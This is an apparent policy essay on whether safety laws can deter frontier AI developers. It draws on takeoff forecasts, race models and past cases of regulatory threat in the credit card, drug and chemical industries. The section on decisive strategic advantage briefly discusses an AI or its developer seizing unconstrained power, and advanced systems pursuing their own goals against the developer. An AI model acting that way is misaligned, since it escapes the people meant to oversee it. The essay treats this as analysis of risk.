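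The slow forecasts are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most mental work. In July 2026, the forecast on the site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median forecast of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. Both medians assume AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80 percent likely.

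| Date | Legal duties that start | Forecasts and targets |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | New York safety frameworks and incident reports; Illinois SB 315 | |
| During 2027 | | Anthropic: AI capable of tasks that take people weeks; Clark: 30% chance of an AI-built successor |
| December 2027 | EU rules for high-risk uses | |
| March 2028 | | OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher |
| August 2028 | EU rules for AI in regulated products | |
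| During 2028 | Illinois audits | |
| End of 2028 | | Clark: 60% chance of an AI-built successor |
| October 2032 | | Metaculus: first general AI system |
| 2047 to 2050 | | Forecasting Research Institute: AGI |

Under the fast forecasts, automated research could arrive at about the same time as the EU rules, before anyone had paid a fine under them. If fines came three years after a violation, a developer that broke the rules on their first day in December 2027 would pay in December 2030. That penalty is four years away for a developer deciding in December 2026 whether to prepare for the rules. With an h of 0.5, the threat in the example would be worth only $36 million to that developer.

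The fast forecasts also come from people at companies trying to build these systems, and OpenAI's date is a goal. But the slow forecasts may be too slow, since the Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

Automating AI research would also not necessarily end law enforcement. Clark's estimate of 60 percent by the end of 2028 corresponds to an h of about 0.35 only if an AI-built successor made the law moot as soon as it appeared, which Clark did not claim. The experts' forecast implies roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, or an h of about 0.02, which would leave the threat at $279 million. An h of 0.5 is therefore extreme compared with published forecasts, even before accounting for the chance that courts would survive.

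New York's reporting duty for AI that companies use internally is its most relevant duty to takeoff, since automated research would probably begin before the public could buy the system doing it. Every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That total includes later fine-tuning, which makes the threshold harder to evade, but a fixed threshold could still become outdated in the way Friedman describes.

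### How uncertainty preserves the threat

Few developers can be certain how fast takeoff will be, and this uncertainty preserves more of the threat than an average forecast suggests. Suppose a developer thinks h is equally likely to be 1 or 0, where 0 means no takeoff. Its average h is 0.5, as in the main example. But the chance that enforcement survives for three years is the average of 5 percent and 100 percent, or about 52 percent, instead of the 22 percent implied by an h of 0.5. The threat is therefore worth $156 million, more than twice the $66 million calculated from the average h.

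The gap widens as the penalty gets further away. At six years, this developer would value the threat at $110 million, compared with $11 million for a developer sure that h was 0.5. Nearly all of the $110 million comes from the possibility that there will be no takeoff. To ignore a distant penalty, a developer must be confident that a takeoff will come first, not just think it likely.

### People with different beliefs

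A company's decisions also depend on people who disagree about takeoff. A chief executive with an h of 0.5 would pay up to $66 million to remove the penalty in the example, while a general counsel who expected no takeoff would recommend paying up to $296 million. Both would approve a $50 million precaution, but only the general counsel would favor a $150 million one, so the outcome would depend on who had the authority to decide.

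Langevoort made a similar point about securities fraud. Law firms and accountants are less likely than managers to see a crisis as the end for them, so boards and shareholders can deter fraud by having them help check what the company publishes. An AI company's lenders, insurers and outside lawyers may likewise expect to be in business in ten years. New York's law also requires large developers' safety frameworks to cover deployment decisions and third-party evaluation. These requirements could give people who expect an ordinary future some influence over a release, although a framework that leaves the final decision to a chief executive who expects takeoff would help much less.

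### Penalties that arrive quickly

Some penalties come too soon for a fast takeoff to weaken them much. With an h of 0.5, a developer expects an 88 percent chance that enforcement will still work in three months, and New York's deadlines for incident reports are far shorter than three months. Infobae reports that the developer must also warn a competent authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

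But the fines are small. The Paypers gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law's strictest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so even the larger fine is at most 0.6 percent of such a company's revenue. A fine that small would do little to change an expensive decision, even if the fine came quickly.

Investors and customers can impose larger losses without waiting for a court. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* measured the losses of companies that had misleadingly inflated their market value. For each inflated dollar, a company lost on average that dollar and about $3.08 more. Only $0.36 of the extra loss came from expected legal penalties, while $2.71 came from lost reputation. The share price fell when investors learned of the misconduct, so shareholders bore most of the loss without waiting for a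 verdict.

An AI developer could suffer a similar loss if the public learned that it had hidden a dangerous test result, especially if it depended on investors for its next funding round. The comparison is weaker for harm to strangers. Investors who have been lied to have a direct reason to stop trusting a company, but customers may keep using a good model even if it endangers people they will never meet. The loss also comes only after someone discovers the misconduct, which could take a long time if the company used the model only internally.

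## The case that a decisive advantage puts the winner beyond the law

Fines, lawsuits and lost investors deter a developer only while it depends on courts, customers and shareholders. A developer that won the race to build far more capable AI might no longer depend on any of them. Governments might be unable to punish it, or it might be rich enough to pay any fine easily. A developer that expects to win therefore has less reason to obey the law during the race.

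A decisive advantage protects only the winner from late penalties, whereas a fast takeoff would weaken them for every developer. The advantage could protect the winner even if AI improved slowly.

### What counts as a decisive advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea of a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a wiki entry that refers readers to the book, defines the term as superiority "sufficient to allow an agent to achieve complete world domination". The agent could be a country, a company or an AI system. The superiority needed depends on what everyone else has, so a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry also lists a 2019 post in which Daniel Kokotajlo argues that even a "soft", or slow, takeoff can lead to such an advantage.

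A developer could escape punishment with much less than world domination, as long as no rival or government could constrain it.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how the first actor to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could forcibly stop every other AI programme and so make its dominance permanent. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), AI systems that could replace human workers might also give their developer a large economic advantage, which it could perhaps turn into stable control. It also raises the question of whether propaganda and persuasion alone would be enough. A developer that got its way through wealth or persuasion could have the law changed rather than defy it.

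### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the first team to build its AI takes the prize. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

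Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

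s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

Adding teams or increasing the enmity between them reduces safety. Raising μ increases safety, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by skipping precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with μ = 2, which means a team can gain up to twice as much from skill as from dropping all its precautions.

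| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can use it to judge when a gamble is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak will cut safety to stay in the race. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts safety if the runner-up is close behind.

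There are exceptions. If skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for all teams to know one another's capabilities than for each to know only its own. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams slightly lowers the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took large risks.

Armstrong and colleagues include no regulator in their model and assume that the first AI will be transformative. The model therefore explains why a company that believed this would cut back on safety, but it provides no evidence that the belief is true.

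### When regulating a race helps

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019 preprint, journal version 2020) adds a simple regulator to a race between two developers. They race through W rounds of work, sharing revenue b in each round, and the first to finish wins a much larger prize B. A careful developer pays a safety cost and moves at a speed of 1. A careless one avoids that cost and moves at a higher speed s, but a setback may wipe out everything it has earned. This happens with probability p if the developer always skips safety, and the probability is proportionally lower if it skips safety only sometimes. In any round, the regulator may also catch a careless developer, which then loses that round's revenue.

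A developer can act safely every time, act unsafely every time, or start safely and then copy whatever its rival did last. Developers tend to imitate whoever is earning more, so profitable conduct spreads.

The results depend on how soon someone can win. The average prize per round (B/W) is much larger than one round's revenue in an early race and much smaller in a late race. Han and colleagues set the prize at 10,000 and a round's revenue at 4, so the prize is worth 100 per round in a race of 100 rounds and 0.01 per round in a race of a million.

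In an early race, revenue hardly matters. Two careful developers can each expect half the prize at normal speed, or B/2W a round. Two careless ones can expect (1 − p) × s × B/2W. Both do better by being careful if:

p > 1 − 1/s

But a careless developer that meets a careful one takes the whole prize, which makes carelessness more tempting. Careful conduct spreads only if:

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If careless developers are one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds are about 33 and 78 percent.

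| Chance that skipping safety ruins the developer | Better for developers if all do the same | Conduct that spreads | Effect of regulation on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Harmful, because it slows them down |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | None |

Regulation therefore helps in an early race only when the risk is in the middle range. With more than two developers, that range extends to every higher level of risk, because one careless developer can win the race.

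In a late race, developers are mostly careful already, and the chance of getting caught matters much more than speed. Han and colleagues find that regulators should watch less closely when a setback is unlikely, because strict monitoring suppresses fast work that would have left developers better off.

The difference between the two races comes from how much of the developer's income the penalty takes. In a race of 100 rounds, a careless developer facing a careful rival earns about 2.4 a round in revenue and 150 a round from the prize, before allowing for setbacks. A regulator that caught it every time would take only the 2.4. In a race of a million rounds, the prize is worth 0.015 a round, and the same regulator would take more than 99 percent of the developer's income.

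This regulator can never deny the winner the prize. If it could, for instance by refusing a licence, careful conduct could spread in the early race. If careless developers had a 50 percent chance of a setback, an additional 56 percent chance of losing the prize to the regulator would be enough to make this happen.

Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the developers' average earnings, so their findings are also little help in judging the public's interest. Even when a setback in their model can hurt others, those others are rival developers. Unsafe work that is profitable for every developer in the race could still be terrible for people outside it.

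In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a similar game in pairs. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of one and brought a larger immediate payoff, but it also raised the player's risk of a setback. The setback applied only to a player who won or tied, so it worked somewhat like a penalty on the winner. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

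Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent did not choose the unsafe option significantly less often than those facing 60 percent. They responded more to their rival, and were more likely to choose it if the rival had just done so. Players who were behind also seemed to take more risks, but this came from an exploratory analysis and was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions. If companies behave the same way, raising an already large penalty may achieve little while their rivals cut corners. However, people playing a short game don't have a company's lawyers or its reasons to protect a reputation.

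### The prize against the penalty

Suppose a developer could raise its chance of winning from 25 to 30 percent by breaking a safety law. The prize is worth $1 trillion and the expected penalty is $5 billion:

Gain from the extra chance = 0.05 × $1 trillion = $50 billion

Net gain from breaking the law = $50 billion − $5 billion = $45 billion

The law would fail to deter this developer even if it could still be enforced in full against the winner. If winning brought complete immunity, the developer would expect to pay only if it lost, a 70 percent chance, so its expected penalty would fall from $5 billion to $3.5 billion. That reduction matters far less to its decision than the size of the prize.

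But a prize of $1 trillion for the winner and nothing for anyone else is an extreme assumption. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time and then combining the changes.

| Assumption | Gain from the extra chance | Gain minus a $5 billion penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The winner keeps $1 trillion and the runner-up gets nothing | $50 billion | $45 billion |
| Shared: the winner gets $600 billion and the runner-up $400 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion |
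| Contested: the winner has a one in five chance of keeping the prize | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Taxed: the government takes half | $25 billion | $20 billion |
| All three, with both companies taxed | $1 billion | −$4 billion |

Sharing makes such a difference because, by winning, the developer gains only the gap between first and second place. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a race between states, similarly finds that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also helps, because neither side can be confident that racing ahead would be worthwhile.

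A tax alone would have to take 90 percent of the prize to cancel the gain in this example, and it would not work against a winner that had become too powerful to tax.

Armstrong and colleagues did not include a tax in their model, but adding one reveals another limit. In the earlier table's race with five teams, an enmity of 0.5 and no knowledge of capabilities, taking a tenth of the winner's benefit lowers the chance of disaster from 20 to 10 percent, because winning is then worth less compared with coming second. At an enmity of 1, the chance stays at 60 percent under any tax short of 100 percent, because teams that see a rival's victory as a catastrophe will race for whatever is left of the prize.

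If the shortcut also created a one in six chance that winning would lead to a disaster that destroyed the prize, the developer's chance of winning and keeping the prize would be 25 percent, the same as without the shortcut. A developer that took this risk seriously would have a selfish reason to be cautious even without a law.

### Evidence that developers reason this way

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei hoped that democracies could turn superiority in AI into a "durable advantage" over autocracies. He called the optimistic outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

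The passage shows that the head of a leading developer takes the idea of a decisive lead seriously. But he was writing about countries, and an alliance of democracies with a durable lead would still have courts that could fine Anthropic. The passage therefore only weakly supports the inference that Anthropic discounts penalties. Anthropic's statement to investors about automating AI development concerns how fast AI might improve, not whether the winner could ignore a court.

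Better evidence would be an internal document or sworn testimony in which executives weighed a legal penalty against the value of finishing first. Han and colleagues used a theoretical model because data on the AI race are hard to get. Their model and the one by Armstrong and colleagues show what follows from assuming that developers want the prize, so neither is evidence of what developers want.

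Governments talk more openly about a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A government that believes this has a reason to go easy on its own leading companies. A developer may therefore expect leniency long before it becomes too powerful to punish, although this too is an inference.

### Whether anyone could win such an advantage

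Leads at the frontier have been short. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

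Competitors are also close behind the leading developers. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been about four months behind the best closed ones. It also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months.

A company's lead can last longer than a model's, because a model may lose first place to a newer one from the same company. OpenAI's score rose from 154.7 with GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to 161.3 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 in June, and the 0.3-point gap is far smaller than the margin of error.

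The effect of a short lead depends on how fast AI is improving. If progress became ten times faster for the leader alone, four months would bring more than three years of progress at today's pace. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might give its owner a decisive advantage over competitors that still had today's systems, but perhaps not over competitors whose systems were only slightly worse. Epoch AI's figures are therefore good evidence that nobody has had a decisive advantage so far. They are weaker evidence about a period when AI does most of the research, and they may miss a lead that a company keeps to itself, because the index covers mostly released models.

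Governments also control the territory, the electricity and the armed forces. A developer needs large data centres, and police can enter one or cut its power without a superintelligence of their own. *Against racing to AGI* expects other states to consider sabotage and military strikes if they fear that a rival's AI will subjugate them, and says either could plausibly stop work at a data centre almost at once. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that, to be decisive, a military advantage would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation.

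That condition is very hard for a company to meet. It matters less if the company gains its power through money or persuasion, since a government that depends on a company's AI may not want to switch it off. The $100 million that Leading the Future's backers planned to spend on American politics is 0.01% of a $1 trillion prize, so a developer that expected to win could afford to spend far more.

The AI might also refuse to serve its developer and hold the decisive advantage itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that advanced systems will probably have their own goals, so using them to gain such an advantage may be a fundamentally flawed strategy.

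A state could also take over the project before the developer benefited from it, and the state would then hold any decisive advantage. If a developer in the example put the chance of a takeover without compensation at 80 percent, its expected gain from the extra chance of winning would fall from $50 billion to $10 billion. Generous compensation would restore much of the gain, and a developer working for the state might also hope for protection from penalties.

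### Whether developers believe in it

The objections about short leads, government force and disobedient AI are all arguments that a developer could not win and hold such an advantage. They affect deterrence only if developers accept them. *To Regulate or Not*, the journal version of Han and colleagues' work, observes that belief in a race for supremacy can have consequences that make the race real, whether or not there is anything to win. A developer that wrongly expected to end up above the law would be just as hard to deter as one that was right.

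A different objection is that developers don't believe they will end up beyond the law. They can see how quickly their own models lose first place, and each has several rivals that also expect to do well. Companies that thought they would soon be beyond the law would also have less reason to care about it, yet people in the industry have spent tens of millions of dollars on elections to shape it. This is only modest evidence, because even a developer that expected to win would have reason to fight a rule that could slow it down first. Similarly, the prospect of a state takeover reduces the temptation only for developers that expect one.

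Even an uncertain prize can tempt a developer to break the law. In the original example, breaking the law pays for any developer that thinks there is more than a one in ten chance that a $1 trillion prize exists and the winner could keep it.

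## What regulatory threats did in other industries

Economists have measured how credit card banks, drug makers and chemical companies responded to the threat of laws that never passed. These cases test the models described earlier because the companies had no new law to comply with.

Researchers cannot directly observe how threatened a company feels, so most of the studies compare companies that had more to fear from a law, or more influence over whether it passed, with companies that had less. If threats change conduct, they should change it more in the first group.

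### Credit card rates after a Senate vote

In 1991 the largest American credit card issuers charged 19.8 percent interest, almost the same as in 1982, and the gap between card rates and short-term market rates had reached a record. On November 11, President George H. W. Bush said he would like card rates to come down. Two days later the Senate voted 74 to 19 to cap them at 14 percent. Banks lobbied hard against the cap, the White House retracted Bush's remark, and by November 19 the House looked unlikely to agree. Many members of Congress still wanted to study the market and return to the question in 12 or 18 months. By late April 1992 the press reported that the threat had eased.

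Stango (2002), in *Strategic Responses to Regulatory Threat in the Credit Card Market*, estimated that average credit card rates fell by 0.5 to 0.65 percentage points within a year, compared with what their earlier behaviour would have predicted, and by 2.2 to 2.5 points within four years. In a sample of nearly 200 issuers, the 20 largest, which politicians had singled out, cut their rates between 1990 and 1992 by 0.5 to 1.3 points more than the smaller ones did. Three of his four estimates of this difference were statistically significant.

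These figures are hard to interpret because most of the fall came after the threat had eased. AT&T and other companies from outside banking had also entered the market and were competing hard, especially with the largest issuers. Better credit scoring let banks offer lower rates to safer customers. Stango accepted that these changes could explain much of the fall.

Stango's evidence from share prices is harder to attribute to other causes. Normally, a rate cut by one bank doesn't help its rivals, because they may have to match it. Under the threat of a cap, the same cut could help them by making the cap less likely. Stango found 18 rate cuts announced by large issuers between 1986 and 1996. Outside the period of threat, rivals' shares hardly reacted, and if anything fell slightly. During the threat, rivals' shares rose by 4 to 6 percent more than the market would have predicted, and the announcing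 bank's shares rose by 11 to 14 percent more. Bigger cuts were worse for rivals in normal times but better for them under the threat, a reversal that competition from AT&T would not produce.

However, the result depends on only three announcements. Large issuers made two others during the threat, but these came so soon after Bush's remark that Stango could not separate their effects from those of the remark. When he also counted cuts that Banc One announced a day after his April cutoff, the effect became smaller and less significant.

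The rivals' gains measure the benefit of free-riding, since shareholders of banks that had done nothing became richer when another bank cut its rates. But the bank that cut its rates gained more, which is more encouraging for voluntary restraint than simple free-rider models would suggest. Stango could not explain this. Banks had not raced to announce first, so he suspected that the early movers were those with the most to lose from a cap or those best able to afford a cut.

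Card rates stayed low after the threat faded. One explanation is that the threat never went away completely. When a rumour later spread that President Clinton was reconsidering a cap, shares in three specialist card companies fell an average of 11 percent in a day, then recovered when the White House denied the rumour. The other explanation is that competition would have kept rates down anyway. The threat may have started a fall that competition then continued, but the data cannot show how much each contributed.

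### Drug prices during the Clinton health reform

American drug prices rose at about three times the rate of inflation in the 1980s and early 1990s, according to the health policy blog The Incidental Economist. In 1990 the drug maker Merck promised to keep its price increases at or below inflation, but no other major company joined it. In January 1993, President Clinton appointed Hillary Clinton to lead a task force on health care, and leaks that spring suggested its plan would control drug prices. By one measure, drug company shares lost more than 40 percent relative to the market over the year in which the task force and the White House developed the plan.

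Other companies then copied Merck. Nine, including Merck, had made the promise by March 1993, and a government document later identified twelve more that made it during the year. The industry's trade association asked the Justice Department for an antitrust exemption so that it could enforce the promise with audits and deal with companies that broke it. The department refused in October.

In *Coordinating on Lower Prices* (2006), Ellison and Wolfram found that drug companies seem to have coordinated their price changes. They studied the list prices of 106 of the best-selling prescription drugs from 1989 to 1996. In the six months to October 1993, companies made 162 price changes, and 82 were increases of about 4.2 percent. No other six-month period had such a large cluster.

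The choice of 4.2 percent is odd for companies that had promised to follow inflation, because annual consumer price inflation had not been above 4.0 percent since July 1991. The only relevant match Ellison and Wolfram found was the 1992 increase in the producer price index for drugs, which the head of the trade association had quoted in a speech. If the companies took the number from there, their benchmark was their own previous price increases.

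Large buyers such as hospitals and pharmacies negotiate discounts from list prices, so Ellison and Wolfram also looked at the prices buyers actually paid for antibiotics. These prices varied less than usual in the same six months, but they had varied about as little in the six months before, and there was no striking cluster. Ellison and Wolfram thought that companies might have wanted only to appear restrained, which they could do through list prices because those were public. Or the companies may have tried to restrain the prices buyers paid and found it too difficult with so many products and buyers.

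To test whether politics was responsible, Ellison and Wolfram compared companies by their exposure to price controls. The government could easily have controlled prices through Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, so companies that sold more drugs to the elderly were more exposed. These companies were more likely to choose the 4.2 percent increase, although the result was significant only at the 10 percent level. In 1992, before the threat peaked, they had been less likely than others to keep their increases near that figure. The reversal is good evidence of a political motive, but it comes from only 23 companies.

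Some of the same companies also increased their political spending. Donations from company political committees grew fastest, on average, at companies with the longest time left on their patents, while companies that sold more to the elderly tended to promise price restraint instead. Ellison and Wolfram suggest that companies may have treated donations and promises as substitutes. Lobbying may therefore replace restraint, as sceptics expect, at some companies in an industry but not at others.

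Congress shelved the health reform in September 1994. Ellison and Wolfram found little evidence that the companies most affected then raised prices faster to recover what they had lost. Customers seem to have kept whatever benefit they had received, though it was smaller than the list prices implied. The threat may also have harmed future patients. Growth in research spending slowed more than sales growth around the time of the debate, possibly because companies expected the government to limit the prices of new drugs.

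### Toxic releases and conservation groups

Credit card and drug companies were responding to particular proposals. Maxwell and colleagues studied a more general threat. From 1987 to 1992, American manufacturers cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 40 percent, although no regulation required it. If companies were trying to prevent such regulation, they should have cut releases more in states where campaigners were stronger.

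The researchers measured campaigners' strength by membership per 1,000 residents in two large conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. A simple comparison of membership and pollution could have misled them, because people who care about the environment may choose to live in cleaner states. They therefore predicted each state's membership from characteristics such as education and voting, and compared that prediction with toxic releases per dollar of industrial output.

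Each additional member per 1,000 residents was associated with a reduction equal to about 5 percent of the average release rate. States averaged 2.2 members per 1,000, and the highest had 8.2, so the estimate implies a difference of about 30 percent between an average state and the state with the most members. But releases were falling everywhere. Even with membership held constant, the rate fell each year by nearly twice the reduction associated with one additional member per 1,000.

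The main weakness is that membership measures more than the threat of a law. Conservationists can also boycott a company, complain to a plant manager or bring a lawsuit, so a company with many of them nearby might cut pollution even if it thought legislation was impossible. The figures also begin in 1987, the first year companies had to report their releases, so they cannot show how quickly pollution was falling before the public could see it.

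Maxwell and colleagues did not test what happens when such a threat fades. Membership per resident declined in 1991 and 1992, but a new threat also appeared then. In February 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut the same 17 chemicals voluntarily, which may have made a federal rule seem more likely. Releases of those chemicals fell by 42 percent from 1991 to 1994, while releases of the other chemicals that companies had to report fell by 22 percent. The EPA also offered good publicity and some technical help, so the extra reduction may not have been a response to a threat.

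### A promise without penalties

Responsible Care, the programme that the chemical industry adopted after the Bhopal disaster, shows how little an industry's promise can add. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices, but they specified procedures, not results. A company could satisfy the pollution code by using less paper in its offices. A board member of the trade association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had not expelled any of them for falling short.

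In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the same federal reports of toxic releases as Maxwell and colleagues. The data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same part of the industry.

The companies that joined were larger and better known than the others, and they polluted more than similar companies. They then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test has limited statistical power because it relies only on companies that joined or left after the programme began. The results suggest that membership did not speed up improvement and may have slowed it.

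But the industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half. Non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox thought the programme might have helped by directing public attention towards companies outside it. Members could use the programme to look responsible without doing much more.

The results are compatible with those of Maxwell and colleagues. Outside pressure may have reduced pollution across the industry even though the programme meant to organise the reduction added nothing. If so, judging the effect of a threat requires measuring actual pollution, including pollution from companies that never signed a promise.

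Responsible Care's codes also covered plant safety and emergency planning, which mattered most after Bhopal. King and Lenox could not measure whether members improved in these areas, because serious accidents are too rare to show whether one company has become safer than another. Members may also have reported their releases more fully than other companies did, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

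The nuclear power industry did better with a programme backed by a regulator. Its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspected plants and twice gave its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute also dealt with fewer companies, which competed less with one another, so the regulator was not the only difference. Still, King and Lenox concluded that an industry programme probably needs well-informed outsiders who can impose penalties.

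### When threats worked

One might expect a threat to work best when it targets only a few companies, lawmakers can see what those companies do, and a specific law could come soon. The four cases support these conditions to different degrees.

| Case | Companies involved | What outsiders could see | The threat | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | Politicians focused on the largest issuers | Interest rates | A 14% cap that had passed the Senate | Lower rates, partly because of competition |
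| Drug prices | More than 20 companies made up 75% of the market | List prices | Leaked plans for price controls | Smaller list price increases, with a weaker effect on prices paid |
| Toxic releases | Manufacturers in seven industries | Yearly reports of releases | Possible state or federal rules | Larger cuts where conservation groups were stronger |
| Responsible Care | 130 members in 1990, 160 in 1996 | Membership and yearly reports of releases | Public anger and possible new rules | No faster improvement than at other companies |

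These cases do not show that an industry has to be concentrated for its companies to coordinate, although a small group may find it easier. The drug industry was not concentrated, yet a large part of it settled on the same price increase. Its trade association had given companies a common promise, and Merck had shown them what to do.

There is better evidence that threats of regulation have more effect on visible firms and visible prices. Large card issuers cut their rates more than small ones, and drug companies showed more restraint in the prices they published than in the prices they charged. An earlier study by Erfle and McMillan, which Ellison and Wolfram describe, found something similar in the oil crisis of the late 1970s. When television news covered oil prices heavily, large American oil companies were more likely to hold down the price of home heating oil relative to the price of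 the oil they sold to power companies. Voters paid for heating oil themselves but had little reason to notice what power companies paid.

Credit cards also allow a comparison between credible and empty threats. In 1986 and 1987, members of Congress introduced eleven bills to cap card interest rates. Most had a single sponsor, and all died in committee. The industry did not expect them to pass, and the largest issuers' rates hardly moved. Four years later the Senate passed a cap, and banks began cutting rates within days. Competition had increased in the meantime, but the contrast suggests that companies respond to how likely a bill is to become law rather than to the number of bills.

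Economists prefer to study threats that begin on a known day, because they can then compare conduct before and after it. Threats without a clear start date may work just as well, but their effects are harder to detect. The fall in toxic releases may be an example.

### How far this applies to frontier AI

Frontier AI easily meets the first condition, since only a handful of companies build the most capable models. It only partly meets the second. Anyone can see whether a developer has published a safety framework or joined a voluntary agreement, but outsiders find it much harder to judge how thoroughly it tested a model or how it uses the model internally. If AI developers behave like drug companies, a threat will affect what they publish more than what they do. AI regulation has only sometimes been a specific and credible threat. Some bills have come close to becoming law, but many others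 have had as little chance as the card bills of the 1980s.

AI also differs from these industries in ways that make restraint harder. A bank that cut its interest rate by a point could estimate the cost and reverse the cut later, but a developer that holds back a model may permanently lose its place to a rival. Lawmakers could also name the interest rate they wanted, whereas they do not know how much testing would make a frontier model safe.

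Another difference is that the harm had already begun when lawmakers and campaigners put pressure on these companies. Consumers were paying high prices, factories were releasing toxic chemicals, and Responsible Care followed a disaster. The studies are therefore evidence that companies respond to laws that do not yet exist, but not that they will restrain themselves before the first serious harm.

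Most of these companies could also expect to be in much the same business ten years later. A bank could accept lower profits for a year or two to avoid a cap that might last for decades. An AI developer that expects a fast takeoff has less reason to make that trade.

The drug study includes a rough test of whether companies with shorter horizons show less restraint. Ellison and Wolfram reasoned that a company whose important patents were about to expire had less to gain from avoiding future price controls, so it should have been less willing to give up profits in 1993. Companies' average remaining patent life ranged from less than six months to 20 years. Stango described an early version of their work as finding that companies with more patent life left held their prices down more. In the published version, those companies were no more likely to choose the 4.2 percent increase. They increased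 their political donations more, but Amgen was far above the rest on both measures and probably accounts for much of that relationship.

The test therefore gives little support to the idea that a short horizon weakens restraint. But a drug company whose patents expire still has other products to sell, and a government can still regulate them. Some AI developers expect a much bigger break with the present than that.

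## What AI companies did while rules were only expected

SB 53, the first American law on catastrophic risks from frontier AI, took effect in California on January 1, 2026. In the two and a half years before that, AI companies made promises at the White House and at a summit in Seoul, published safety frameworks, and prepared for laws once they knew the dates. These promises resemble those of the card banks and drug makers, but there is less evidence about what caused them. The best controlled evidence is about companies that use AI, and it predates ChatGPT.

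### An experiment with 1,245 managers

The managers in the survey experiment by Cuéllar, Larsen, Lee and Webb worked in American health care, transport and retail businesses and took part in August 2019. The working paper by Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, explains the design. The researchers left out businesses with fewer than 50 employees and people who admitted to not paying full attention.

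Every manager first read that early adopters of AI were already profiting from it. The control group then read a text that didn't mention law but said businesses should think about bias, safety, privacy and whether they could explain their algorithms. The other managers read one of the four texts about law. The text on a general AI law described the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in Congress that would have made companies disclose how their AI systems worked and affected people. Because the control group also read about safety, a reminder that AI can cause harm doesn't fully explain the differences between the groups.

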